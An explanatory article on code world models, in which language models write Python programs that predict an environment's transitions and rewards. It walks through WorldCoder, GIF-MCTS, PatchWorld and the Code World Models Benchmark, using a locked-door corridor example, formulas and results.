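# World models written as programs: how agents learn readable code for how an environment works

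## What it means to write a world model as a program

A world model lets an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, predict what an action will do in a given state. The agent can then try out actions in simulation before committing to one. Many world models are neural networks, which store their knowledge in millions of numerical weights. A code world model is instead a piece of source code, usually Python. A language model (a neural network that produces text, including programs) writes the code from observations of the environment, a written description, or both. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term.

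### A corridor with a locked door

A simple example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. A key lies in cell 0, a locked door fills cell 3 and a flag stands in cell 4. The agent starts in cell 1 and has to reach the flag. It has four actions: step left, step right, take the key when standing on it, and unlock the door from the neighbouring cell while holding the key.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the corridor, it consists of the agent's cell, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is locked. This state is symbolic, meaning that it describes the situation with named objects and values instead of pixels. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a number for how good the outcome is. The reward is 1 for reaching the flag, which ends the episode, and 0 for everything else. A transition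 is a record of one step that contains the state, action, next state and reward.

The core of a world model is its transition function, which maps a state and an action to the next state. Suppose a language model has read a description of the four actions, but the description does not mention that a locked door blocks the way. It might write this:

```python
KEY, DOOR, FLAG = 0, 3, 4

def transition(state, action):
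    s = dict(state)                       # copy the old state
    if action == "left":
        s["agent"] = max(s["agent"] - 1, 0)
    elif action == "right":
        s["agent"] += 1
    elif action == "take" and s["agent"] == KEY:
        s["has_key"] = True
    elif action == "unlock" and s["agent"] == DOOR - 1 and s["has_key"]:
        s["locked"] = False
    return s
```

From the starting state, the action "right" gives cell 2, and in the real corridor the agent does end up in cell 2. A second "right" gives cell 3. That prediction is wrong, because the real agent bumps into the locked door and stays where it is. The fault lies in one line, `s["agent"] += 1`, which moves the agent without checking the door. The repair is to put a condition in front of it:

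```python
    elif action == "right":
        if not (s["agent"] == DOOR - 1 and s["locked"]):
            s["agent"] += 1
```

A language model can make this repair itself. In refinement, it receives its own program and transitions that the program gets wrong, and returns a corrected version. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) gives a real example of the same mistake. A language model's program for a small grid world checked for walls before moving the agent forward, but not for locked doors. After the agent tried to walk through a locked door, the next version of the program checked for those too.

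To act on its predictions, the agent also needs a reward function, the part of the world model that rates outcomes and checks whether the goal has been reached. In the corridor, this is one predicate, a true-or-false condition on the state: `s["agent"] == FLAG`. A planner then tries action sequences inside the program and picks the best. With the faulty program, it finds a three-step plan, "right" three times, which fails at the second step. With the corrected program, the shortest plan has seven steps: left, take, right, right, unlock, right, right. There are 16,384 sequences of seven actions, few enough for a computer to try them all. Larger problems need a more selective planner such as Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures and runs more simulations on the promising branches.

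The usual measure of such a program is its transition accuracy, the share of recorded transitions that it predicts correctly. Before reaching the flag, the agent can be in ten states with four actions in each, which makes forty possible transitions. The faulty program predicts 38 of them correctly, or 95 per cent, but both errors involve the locked door, which the agent must get past to reach the flag. Many systems therefore let a planner use a program only after it passes an acceptance test, usually perfect accuracy on a sample of transitions. Even this test catches the fault only if the sample includes a transition in which the agent walks into the locked door.

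The standard formal description of this setup is the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$ of states, actions, transition function, reward function and discount factor. The agent tries to maximize $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps into the future. A discount factor below 1 makes late rewards worth less than early ones, so a planner prefers the shortest route that its world model allows, and in the faulty corridor this preference leads the planner to the model's error.

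### Predictions from weights

A neural world model does the same job but has no lines of code to inspect. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, a leading example. One network compresses each camera image or game screen into a compact internal representation. Other networks use past representations and actions to predict the next representation, the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent learns its behaviour from short sequences of these predictions. With a single configuration, Dreamer outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from pixels, without human examples. Nobody had to tell it what a door or a key is. But if it wrongly predicted that an agent could walk through a locked door, nobody could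 fix the error by editing a line of code. The model would need further training, which adjusts weights that other predictions also depend on.

An observer who sees only a network's accurate predictions cannot tell whether its weights contain a general law or a collection of shortcuts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 would be a perfect fit). They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, but the search returned nonsensical formulas, a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. The same difficulty applies to an agent's world model, although this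 network is not one, because it predicts sequences and has no actions to choose.

A world model written as code can still get the law wrong. In *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), three language models wrote baseline code world models for a simulated arm with two joints. Every program moved the fingertip as if it were a free-floating point instead of computing its position from the joint angles, which made planning worse. Unlike in the planetary case, anyone who knows how an arm works can find this mistake by reading the program.

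### What code world models usually assume

The corridor was an easy case because it relied on assumptions common to most early code world models. The first is that someone supplies the symbolic state. Tang and colleagues represent a state as a set of objects with named fields; a door has one field for open or closed and another for locked or unlocked. They list this reliance on symbolic states among their method's limitations, since the real world is messy and continuous and some other component must first turn images into objects. Symbolic states can also contain continuous values, as in the physics simulations that Dainese and colleagues model.

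The rules must also fit into a program of reasonable length. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work with text, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a program the natural choice when the rules are fixed and can be expressed in code, as with board games or software tools. But nobody can write the rules down in advance when the outcome depends on everyday common sense or on the odd behaviour of rarely visited websites.

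Both Tang and colleagues and Dainese and colleagues also assume a deterministic environment, where each action in each state has exactly one outcome. The transition function is then an ordinary function, $s' = f(s, a)$. In a stochastic environment, the same action in the same state can have different outcomes, so the function has to return probabilities, $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Suppose the lock in the corridor jams one time in ten. The record will soon contain two transitions with the same state and action but different next states. No deterministic program can reproduce both, so an acceptance test that requires perfect accuracy will reject every candidate. Later systems, such as PoE-World, represent chance in the code itself. PoE-World does this by combining hundreds of small weighted programs.

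The last common assumption is full observation, meaning that the agent sees everything that affects what happens next. In a partially observed environment, a hidden state produces the observations, and the agent sees only those. If the corridor's state left out the lock, a step to the right from cell 2 would sometimes fail for no visible reason, and the agent might be unable to tell this from chance.

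Dainese and colleagues also require a written description of the environment detailed enough to infer its rules. Tang and colleagues supply only a goal in words, such as "open the door", so the agent must learn the rules by acting.

### From planning languages to Python

People were writing down the rules of an environment for a separate program to plan with long before language models existed. In 1998 the committee of a planning competition published a common notation for such rules, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes the language's purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which hold afterwards. In the paper's example, somebody carries a briefcase between home and work. The briefcase must be at the starting point before it can be moved,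 and afterwards it and everything inside it are at the destination. Whatever the effects do not mention stays as it was, as with the copying line in the corridor program. The language deliberately leaves out any advice on which action to choose. The planner makes that choice, and code world models divide the work in the same way. The weakness of this approach was that people had to write the rules by hand.

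In *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008) had an agent learn such rules from experience. They describe a state as a collection of objects, each belonging to a class, and attach the rules to the classes. Their main example is a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid with 26 pieces of wall. A conventional learner has to discover separately at each location that a wall blocks the taxi. In their representation all walls behave the same way, so the agent can learn the rule for the whole grid from a few collisions. The algorithm learns by elimination. If driving east moves the taxi one cell both with and without a wall to its west, the algorithm drops the western wall from the conditions for driving east. The designer still has to supply the list of possible conditions, such as "touches a wall to the north".

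Program induction, the automatic search for a program that reproduces given data, allowed richer rules. Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs*, built a small language for grid worlds called Autumn and an algorithm that writes programs in it. The algorithm takes a series of screens and the user's clicks and key presses. It identifies the objects, tracks them from screen to screen, and looks for a visible condition that explains each change. If it finds none, it invents a hidden variable. In one game, modelled on *Mario*, every shot costs a coin, but the number of coins never appears on the screen. A click sometimes fires a bullet and sometimes does nothing, and the algorithm has to infer a hidden coin count to explain the difference. The algorithm recovered 27 of 30 programs in the team's own collection and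 21 of 27 in a collection of games from other researchers.

In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later used Autumn to define 43 small worlds for testing human and AI learners. Players first explore a world without a goal, then have to fill in hidden parts of a screen, notice a changed rule or reach a target arrangement. The 517 human participants did substantially better than five frontier AI models.

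A small language makes the search for a program manageable, but it can only describe the kinds of worlds its designers had in mind. Python has no such limit, but it allows far too many programs to search blindly. Language models help because they have already learned a good deal about doors, keys and games, and they can write and debug code. In 2024, Tang and colleagues, with WorldCoder, and Dainese and colleagues independently proposed having language models write the whole world model in Python. By 2026, the model could be written by a coding agent, a language model that runs and edits files on its own. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) studies agents that write a Python model of a game while playing it, without changing their own weights.

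### Simulating a world and building a simulation

A language model can also serve as a world model directly. Given a description of the corridor, it can predict what happens if the agent steps right from cell 2. The planner then needs a new prediction from the language model for every step of every future it considers. In the approach of Tang and colleagues, the language model "does not simulate the world, but instead builds a simulation of the world". The planner then runs this program without calling the language model again until something needs correcting.

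Language models and programs make different kinds of errors when used as world models. According to Li and colleagues, specially trained language models predict single steps in some structured text environments with about 99 per cent accuracy. If errors at that rate were independent, only about 60 per cent of fifty-step simulations would be free of them. A deterministic program applies its rules the same way every time, so it errs only where a rule is wrong, and those errors are easy to reproduce. However, a language model can make a sensible guess about an action that nobody foresaw, whereas the corridor program, given the action "kick", returns the old state unchanged.

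Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is a language model trained on traces of running Python code, rather than a world model written as a program. *CWM* (2025) presents this training as a way to improve code generation, although surveys such as *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) list the model beside WorldCoder.

The corridor has only forty transitions, so anyone can check the program against all of them. Larger environments have too many to check this way, which raises several questions. Can a language model find the right program from the few transitions an agent records? How does the program handle an action that can have more than one outcome? Does it contain general rules or a list of memorized cases? Forty `if` statements, one per transition, would pass every test in this corridor but would not work in a corridor of six cells. Does a planner that relies on the program reach its goal, given that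 the shortest plan may go through a door the program wrongly treats as open? How much of this can a person find out by reading the code?

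## WorldCoder: learning the rules by acting and debugging

WorldCoder's agent starts with only a goal stated in words and has to learn the environment's rules by acting. Tang and colleagues presented the system in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

### From random actions to a plan

The agent starts by taking random actions, ten by default, before any learning begins. It stores each one as a transition, together with the current goal and a flag for whether the episode ended. GPT-4, the language model in Tang and colleagues' experiments, then writes a transition function for the rules and a reward function for the goal. Each request contains seven stored transitions, drawn at random, with a short note on what changed, such as "Nothing happened". It also contains a template with the names of the object classes, which in the grid worlds are Agent, Key, Door, Goal, Wall, Box,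 Ball and Lava. GPT-4 isn't given any rules to start from, but these names hint at what some of them are.

WorldCoder then runs the two functions on every stored transition, including those GPT-4 has not seen. If any prediction is wrong, it asks GPT-4 to refine the program. The request contains the faulty program, one transition it gets wrong, the wrong prediction (or the error message, if the code crashed) and a few transitions it gets right. The repairs continue until the program passes or the system reaches its limit of 50 requests.

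Once a program passes, a planner uses it to look for a route to the goal. The agent follows that route, except that one action in twenty is random. The agent adds every new transition to the record, and if a transition contradicts the program, another round of refinement begins.

Tang and colleagues say that refinement suits world models because these programs tend to have many special cases but no intricate algorithms. For example, a few examples are enough to infer that boxes cannot pass through walls, and each failure adds one more case to the code.

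### Fitting the record and reaching the goal

A program has to meet two constraints before the agent stops revising it. Write $B$ for the record, $\hat T$ for the program's transition function and $\hat R_g$ for its reward function under the goal $g$. The reward function returns a pair: the reward $r$, and a marker $d$ that is 1 if the action has completed the goal and 0 otherwise. The data-fit constraint is

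$$\forall (s,a,r,s',g,d)\in B:\quad \hat T(s,a)=s' \ \text{ and }\ \hat R_g(s,a,s')=(r,d).$$

The program must reproduce every stored transition exactly, including its reward. This is the strictest form of acceptance test, and it uses the agent's whole record as the sample.

The optimism constraint concerns what the program implies about the future. For an episode that starts in state $s_0$ with goal $g$, it requires that

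$$\exists\, a_1,s_1,\dots,a_\ell,s_\ell:\quad \hat T(s_{i-1},a_i)=s_i \ \text{ for every } i, \ \text{ and }\ \hat R_g(s_{\ell-1},a_\ell,s_\ell)=(r,1) \ \text{ with } r>0.$$

The program must predict that some sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal and earns a positive reward.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has walked into the locked door but has never touched the key. A program that treats the door as a permanent wall fits everything the agent has observed, but it makes the flag unreachable. The planner then finds no route, and an agent that only had to fit its data could do no better than act at random. The optimism constraint rules this program out. GPT-4 receives the program and the starting state and must explain why the goal is out of reach, which subgoals would lead to it, and what the code is missing. Given a key and a locked door, it is likely to write a rule that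 the key opens the door, which the agent can then test.

Optimism about the unknown is an old principle in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. Tang and colleagues turned it into a yes-or-no condition that a planner can check. Meeting the condition does not make a program more likely to be true. A program in which the agent walks straight through the door would also meet it, until the agent tried this and recorded a transition that contradicted the program.

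### Rewards that do not exist

The same constraint can lead the agent to invent a reward. If the agent has never received a reward, its data don't show what earns one, but the program must still include a rewarded outcome. Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has the goal "open the door with the key" but hasn't found the key. A reward function that rewards touching the key would satisfy the optimism constraint. The agent then goes to the key and touches it. The environment returns no reward, but the agent is now next to the key it needs for the door. Because this transition violates the data-fit constraint, GPT-4 has to rewrite the reward function to reward something else.

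In one run, the agent had to pick up a green box beyond a locked door. Its random actions had only turned it left and right, so the first program covered only turning. To make the goal reachable, GPT-4 invented a rule for moving forward, which the agent had never managed to do, and later rules for picking up, dropping and unlocking things. Some of these were wrong. One version let the agent pick up only objects in its own cell, so the agent tried to step onto the key and found that the key blocked its way. The next version correctly let it pick up an object in the cell in front, though the agent had not yet tried this. The agent learned from further failures what happens to a door when the key turns, and that it must put the key down before picking up the box.

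The reward function went through a similar change. An early guess gave 1 point for each step towards the box and 100 for picking it up. A later one gave 1 point for holding the green box and nothing for anything else, which was correct even though the agent had not yet held the box.

The agent learned a correct model of this environment from scratch in at most 100 actions. It failed without the optimism constraint. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also failed, even with 300 million actions and the same symbolic states.

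### Choosing which draft to repair

Each refinement produces a new program, and GPT-4 may return a different one each time it receives the same request. After a few rounds there are many drafts that could be repaired next. Always choosing the best one risks getting stuck on a draft with a flaw that GPT-4 cannot fix, while repairing all of them equally often wastes calls on hopeless drafts.

WorldCoder makes this choice with REx, an algorithm from Tang, Hu and colleagues' *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024). REx treats each draft as an arm of a slot machine, where a pull is one attempt at repair and a win is a program that passes everything. Each draft has a score $h$ between 0 and 1. In WorldCoder, $h$ is the number of stored transitions the draft explains, divided by the total number of transitions and starting situations. If the draft explains every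 transition, the numerator also includes the number of starting situations from which it makes the goal reachable. With 18 transitions and 2 starting situations, a draft that explains every transition but offers no route to the goal scores 18/20, or 0.9. A draft that explains only 12 transitions scores 0.6, whether or not it offers a route.

REx then draws a random number for each draft from the distribution

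$$\text{Beta}\big(1+C\,h,\ 1+C\,(1-h)+N\big)$$

and repairs the draft with the highest draw. Here $N$ is the number of failed attempts to repair that draft, and $C$ is a setting that controls how much the score matters. The average draw is $(1+Ch)/(2+C+N)$. With $C=10$, a fresh draft with a score of 0.9 averages 0.83 and one with a score of 0.6 averages 0.58. After six failed repairs the better draft has fallen to 0.56, so the weaker one becomes the more likely choice. Because the draws are random, it may get a turn earlier, and no draft's chance ever falls to zero. Writing a new program from scratch is one more arm of the machine.

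Tang, Hu and colleagues tested REx on programming competitions, visual puzzles and a software verification task. It typically needed 1.5 to 5 times fewer calls to the language model than fixed strategies, such as always repairing the best draft, but it saved no calls on introductory programming problems. The main gain was in fewer calls, since REx usually solved only slightly more problems in the end. Dainese and colleagues made the same choice using a tree search over drafts.

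### How many actions the agent needs

Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on how long learning can take. Under certain assumptions, the agent reaches its goal after at most

$$D \times (K+1)$$

actions. $D$ is the diameter of the environment: take the shortest route between every pair of states, and $D$ is the length of the longest of these. $K$, the logical dimensionality, measures how many separate facts the agent might have to learn. It is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one is independent of the rest, meaning that some candidate program gets that transition wrong and all the others right.

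In the proof, the optimism constraint ensures that the agent's program always contains a route to the goal. If the agent follows the route, it either reaches the goal or meets a transition that the program predicted wrongly. The program had explained all earlier transitions, so the new one is independent of them. There can be at most $K$ such transitions, and the agent finds each within $D$ actions. One last plan of at most $D$ actions then reaches the goal.

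For example, an agent might be in a row of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, where entering one of them gives a reward. The agent knows how to step left and right, but not which cell gives the reward. The diameter is 4, the distance from one end to the other. There are five candidate programs, one for each cell. $K$ is 5, because for each cell the observation "entering this cell gave no reward" contradicts one program and agrees with the other four. The theorem gives a limit of 4 × (5 + 1) = 24 actions. An agent that starts in the middle and guesses as badly as possible (cell 1, then 3, then 0, then 4) needs only 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10.

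The limit is more useful when there are many rules. Ten yes-or-no rules, such as whether each of ten kinds of object blocks the way, allow 1,024 programs. If each transition reveals one rule, $K$ is only 10, and with a diameter of 4 the limit is 44 actions. Random exploration can need exponentially many actions.

The theorem assumes an optimal planner, deterministic rules and a true model that is among the programs the agent searches. It also assumes that the language model always finds a program that meets both constraints, so the theorem limits the number of actions but not the number of calls to the language model. The proof assumes that no plan is longer than $D$, although a plan made with a program that has missed a shortcut could be longer. The diameter must also be finite, which excludes dead ends. In Sokoban, the first game in the experiments, the player can push boxes but not pull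 them, so a box in a corner stays there and some states cannot be reached from others.

Python easily meets the assumption about the search space because it can express any rule a computer can follow, but this makes $K$ enormous. For any state and action, there is a program that is right everywhere except there. In the corridor with its forty possible transitions, $K$ would then be at least forty, and the theorem's guarantee would be little better than trying every transition. In practice the agent learns much faster because GPT-4 proposes sensible rules first, which the theorem does not account for.

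### Sokoban, Minigrid and AlfWorld

In Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a target. WorldCoder received the goal "win the game" and built its model over the first 50 actions. The program also worked on levels with more boxes, though levels with five or more were too hard for the planner. Deep reinforcement learning methods, including PPO and DreamerV3, train neural networks by trial and error and took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes.

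Those networks had to learn from scratch what a box is, whereas GPT-4's training data almost certainly included text about Sokoban, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between 50 actions and a million therefore reflects prior knowledge as well as the advantage of code. Tang and colleagues made two further comparisons to separate these effects. ReAct, in which a language model reasons in words before choosing each action, had the same knowledge of the game but solved only 15 per cent of basic levels, give or take 8 points. Knowing the rules was evidently not enough to play well without a planner. ReAct also needs a paid call to the language model at every step, while WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens (pieces of text), which cost about $15, and could then keep playing at no further cost.

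The other comparison added a pair of teleporters to each Sokoban level, which stopped working when a box blocked them. A memorized copy of Sokoban would not include these rules. WorldCoder learned them, including the effect of the box, and used the teleporters to solve levels faster. This is good evidence that the program came partly from experience, but it is a modest test of generalization, since teleporters are common in games and most of Sokoban's rules still applied. The later work on ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on games whose rules they cannot know in advance.

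The optimism constraint made little difference in Sokoban, where the player earns a reward for each box on a target and random moves soon earn some reward. It mattered more in Minigrid, a collection of small grid worlds where the only reward comes at the end. Tang and colleagues arranged five of these worlds in a sequence and let the agent carry its program from one to the next.

| Environment | Goal in words | What the agent had to add to its program |
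|---|---|---|
| Empty room | "get to the green goal square" | The first rules and a reward function |
| Door and key | "use the key to open the door and get to the goal" | Rules for keys and doors, learned by trying them out |
| Unlock | "open the door" | Only a new reward function, without further exploration |
| Fetch | "fetch a green ball" | New rules and a new reward function |
| Unlock and pick up | "pick up the red box" | More rules, learned from a few further tries |

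WorldCoder benefits most clearly from keeping rules and goals in separate functions in the third environment. The agent already knew how doors and keys worked, so for a new goal it needed only a new reward function to test for success. When the goal changes, GPT-4 receives reward functions for earlier goals as examples. To write one for "pick up the yellow box", it can copy the function for a grey box and change the colour.

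Even so, GPT-4 made mistakes. When the agent used the reward function GPT-4 wrote for a new goal without checking that the goal was reachable, it had trouble following the new instructions, for instance when moving from the second environment to the third. The optimism constraint caught many of these errors before the agent acted. It mattered even more when the agent learned each environment from scratch, because WorldCoder then solved the harder ones only with the constraint. By comparison, PPO needed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps in most of the five environments and never solved the last.

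The largest test was AlfWorld, which simulates household tasks, such as heating an egg and putting it somewhere, with many kinds of objects and longer plans. WorldCoder wrote programs of more than 250 lines. It typically completed a task in the first episode, after about 20 exploratory steps, and used later episodes for small corrections, such as adding the rule that the agent can't take an object out of a closed container. Without the optimism constraint, it earned no reward. Tang and colleagues also helped the planner, a version of MCTS, by adding a score that favoured plans whose description shared words with the goal.

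The WorldCoder paper includes the full code of one AlfWorld program. The program's transition function passes the action "heat" to a function that contains only a comment and the Python command `pass`, so a planner that tried to heat an object would get no next state. The same file contains a working version for microwaves, but it is never used. The program can pass the data-fit test only if the recorded data includes no heating.

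### Refinement since 2024

These results date from when GPT-4 was the best available model for repairing code. Later work has changed how systems choose what to repair. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, a 2026 paper on code repair, the choice depends on what a proposed repair would change in the program, whereas REx uses only a draft's score and its number of failed repairs. *TGPR* (2025) uses a search like REx only while training a language model, which then debugs without search.

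Repairing a program is also not always better than writing a new one. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared seven language models and found that the better choice depends on the model. The hardest errors to repair were those where the code runs but gives a wrong answer, and most failures of a world model are of this kind.

Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, rebuilt the refinement loop for text-based environments, such as an online shop, the word game Wordle and AlfWorld. Their system learns without exploring, from logs that contain only another agent's actions and the text that followed them. That text may leave out important facts, such as what is inside a closed drawer, so the program maintains a belief, its best summary of the situation so far. It updates the belief after each action and uses it to predict the next text.

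PatchWorld also selects its examples more carefully. WorldCoder draws seven transitions at random, and most of them may show the same thing. PatchWorld groups transitions by type of action and outcome and takes up to 60 from across the groups, so that the examples given to the language model include both successful and failed uses of "take". If they included only successes, nothing in them would require the program to include the conditions for failure. Replacing this selection with random sampling cut the share of tasks completed by 12.9 percentage points in one version of the system.

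For each repair, the language model receives up to 16 failures, with crashes listed before wrong wording, and a summary of what they have in common. In a maze game, an early program ended the game whenever the text contained the word "Success", which also appeared in an example in the opening instructions. The failures revealed this mistake, and tightening the check reduced errors from 127 to 109.

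WorldCoder tests a program on the same record that supplies the examples for writing it. PatchWorld's most important change is that it accepts a repair only if the repair reduces errors on a second set of logs, separate from the set used to write the first draft. This makes it harder for a program to pass by memorizing its examples. The protection is only partial because the language model also receives failures from the second set during repair, so Bai and colleagues used a third set for the final evaluation.

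None of the programs became perfect, so a requirement of perfect accuracy like WorldCoder's would have rejected them all. PatchWorld keeps the best program it has. With the language model Qwen3-Coder, at most 15 rounds and about 28 calls per environment reduced the total number of errors on the second set from 17,510 to 3,741. Nearly all the errors disappeared in a science simulation, but only 6 per cent did in Wordle. Repairs with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removed 12 per cent of errors overall. Bai and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the first draft, but DeepSeek's first drafts contained only about a third as many errors as Qwen's.

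To test whether such imperfect programs are useful, Bai and colleagues had a language model propose several actions, used the program to predict the result of each, and let a language model choose. Agents with PatchWorld completed 76.4 per cent of tasks on average, against 64.4 per cent with WorldCoder's method. The test did not suit WorldCoder, which could not explore and could look only one step ahead. An agent with no world model completed 74.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five runs, so the benefit of PatchWorld's program was small. Predicting results with a language model instead gave a similar success rate, 75.7 per cent, but cost more because it took about 64,000 tokens per task.

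More accurate predictions did not always lead to better choices. A second version of PatchWorld added a table of texts from the training logs. Its score for matching the real wording rose from 0.57 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the success rate fell from 76.4 to 72.9 per cent. A neural model trained to predict the text scored 0.85, but agents that used it completed only 63.5 per cent of tasks. To choose well, an agent needs to know how the results of its actions differ, and much of the text is the same whichever action it takes.

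## The Code World Models Benchmark: accurate programs that still plan badly

PatchWorld's agents sometimes made worse choices when using the more accurate of two programs. Dainese and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2024 with the Code World Models Benchmark, which gives each program one score for its predictions and another for how well an agent plans with it.

### Eighteen environments and two scores

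The benchmark contains 18 environments from Gymnasium, a standard library of test problems for reinforcement learning. In six of them, the agent picks each action from a short list, as in Blackjack or a taxi game on a grid. In the other twelve, each action is one or more continuous numbers, mostly the forces at the joints of a simulated robot.

For each environment, the language model receives a text description, adapted from the library's documentation, and a fixed record of past play. The record usually holds ten trajectories of at most 100 steps each, five from random play and five from a better but imperfect player. Unlike in WorldCoder, no agent explores the environment, so the language model cannot collect transitions that the record lacks.

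The first score is the program's accuracy on this record:

$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tfrac13\,\mathbf 1[\hat s'_i=s'_i]+\tfrac13\,\mathbf 1[\hat r_i=r_i]+\tfrac13\,\mathbf 1[\hat d_i=d_i]\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of transitions, hats mark the program's predictions, and $d$ records whether the episode has ended. Each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the prediction matches and 0 otherwise. If a program gets every next state and reward wrong but always predicts that the episode continues, it still scores about a third, because few transitions end an episode.

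The second score is the normalized return:

$$\mathcal R=\frac{G_{\text{program}}-G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{true}}-G_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{program}}$ is the total reward a planner earns with the program, $G_{\text{true}}$ is what the same planner earns with the true environment, and $G_{\text{random}}$ is what random play earns. A score of 0 means the planner did only as well as random play, and 1 means it did as well as it would with the true environment. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot must run, random play earned −304.5, the planner earned 893.3 with the true environment, and it earned −22.8 with GPT-4 Turbo's program. The normalized return is 281.7 / 1197.8, or about 0.235.

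### A tree of drafts

Dainese and colleagues developed GIF-MCTS (Generate, Improve and Fix with Monte Carlo Tree Search) to write the programs. It searches through drafts of a program the way a planner searches through actions. Each node of the tree holds a complete program, and each branch is one request to the language model.

GIF-MCTS makes three kinds of request. "Generate" keeps only the opening lines of a draft and asks for a new continuation. It keeps two more lines at each level of the tree, so the search can try several continuations of one promising beginning. "Improve" gives one wrong prediction and asks for an explanation of the error before the rewrite. "Fix" is for programs that crash, and includes the error message. A program that crashes has an accuracy of 0, so an ordinary search would abandon it, even if a single mistake caused the crash. GIF-MCTS temporarily values it at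 0.99, which forces at least one repair attempt, and gives up after three failures.

At each node, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

$$v+0.1\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $v$ is the branch's estimated accuracy, $N$ is the number of visits to the node, and $n$ is the number of requests of the same kind already made from it. After ten visits, the second term is 0.11 for a kind of request tried once and 0.06 for one tried five times. The search therefore moves on from a kind of request that keeps bringing nothing new.

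Fixing crashes mattered most. Without it, the average return of Llama 3's programs on the discrete environments fell from 0.83 to 0.55 in a single run. "Improve" requests contributed less, and GPT-4 Turbo produced its best programs for the discrete environments using only "generate" requests.

| Language model | Method | Requests | Discrete: accuracy | Discrete: return | Continuous: accuracy | Continuous: return |
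|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | GIF-MCTS | 50 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 70B | WorldCoder | 50 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GIF-MCTS | 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | WorldCoder | 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

GIF-MCTS had the best results throughout, although its lead with GPT-4 Turbo on the discrete environments is within the margin of error. Its lead in accuracy on the continuous environments comes mostly from four where WorldCoder's program scored 0. The WorldCoder in this table is Dainese and colleagues' reimplementation of an early version. It writes one program, then repairs complete drafts and rates them by accuracy alone. It leaves out the agent's exploration and the optimism constraint, which requires the program to predict that some plan leads to a reward.

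### One missing reward

In every row, accuracy is higher than return. For the discrete environments, these averages understate the gap. In Mountain Car and Acrobot, the planner did no better than random play even with the true environment. Normalizing the return would require dividing by zero, so the average return covers only the other four environments. On those four, GIF-MCTS with GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.98 in accuracy and 0.81 in return. In the taxi game, the two methods produced programs with the same accuracy, 0.99, but returns of 0.87 and 0.67. Some of this is noise, since each return is an average over only ten episodes.

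Dainese and colleagues attribute much of the gap to wrong predictions about how episodes end. A trajectory has at most one ending, and few endings are successes, so a mistake about success barely lowers a program's accuracy but can make the planner fail completely.

Suppose the record for the corridor contains 100 transitions, one of which reaches the flag. A program has all the rules of movement right, but it counts the cells from 1 when it checks for the goal, so it checks whether the agent is in cell 5, which does not exist. It predicts 99 of the 100 transitions correctly. The benchmark's formula gives it 0.993, because it also gets the next state right in the remaining transition. But the program predicts a total reward of 0 for every sequence of actions, so the one seven-step plan that reaches the flag looks no better than the other 16,383 sequences of that length. The agent does no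 better than acting at random, and its normalized return is close to 0.

A second program has the right reward function but lets the agent walk through the left-hand wall into cell −1. If five of the 100 transitions are bumps into that wall, the program's accuracy is 0.983, lower than the first program's. The planner still finds the shortest route, which never touches the wall. WorldCoder's optimism constraint would reject the first program and keep the second, even though the first is more accurate.

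Dainese and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the game Read to Fight Monsters. Two monsters and two items are on a small grid. A manual explains which item works against which monster and which team each monster belongs to. The agent has to pick up the right item and defeat the monster from the target team. In the simplified version, the manual is the same in every episode, and the monsters stand still instead of moving at random.

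GIF-MCTS reached an accuracy of 0.71 and a return of 0.31 with ten requests to GPT-4 Turbo, and 1.00 on both measures with 50. More requests raised WorldCoder's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.64, but its return fell from 0.22 to −0.06, no better than random play. Dainese and colleagues conclude that planning needs completely accurate predictions. These runs don't establish that, because no program had an accuracy between 0.71 and 1.00. An accuracy of 0.95 might have been enough, depending on where the program's errors were.

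In one of Llama 3's programs for this game, which the paper prints in full, the `step` function never adds an item to the player's inventory. Because of this error, a player who starts empty-handed can never win in the program, whatever the planner tries.

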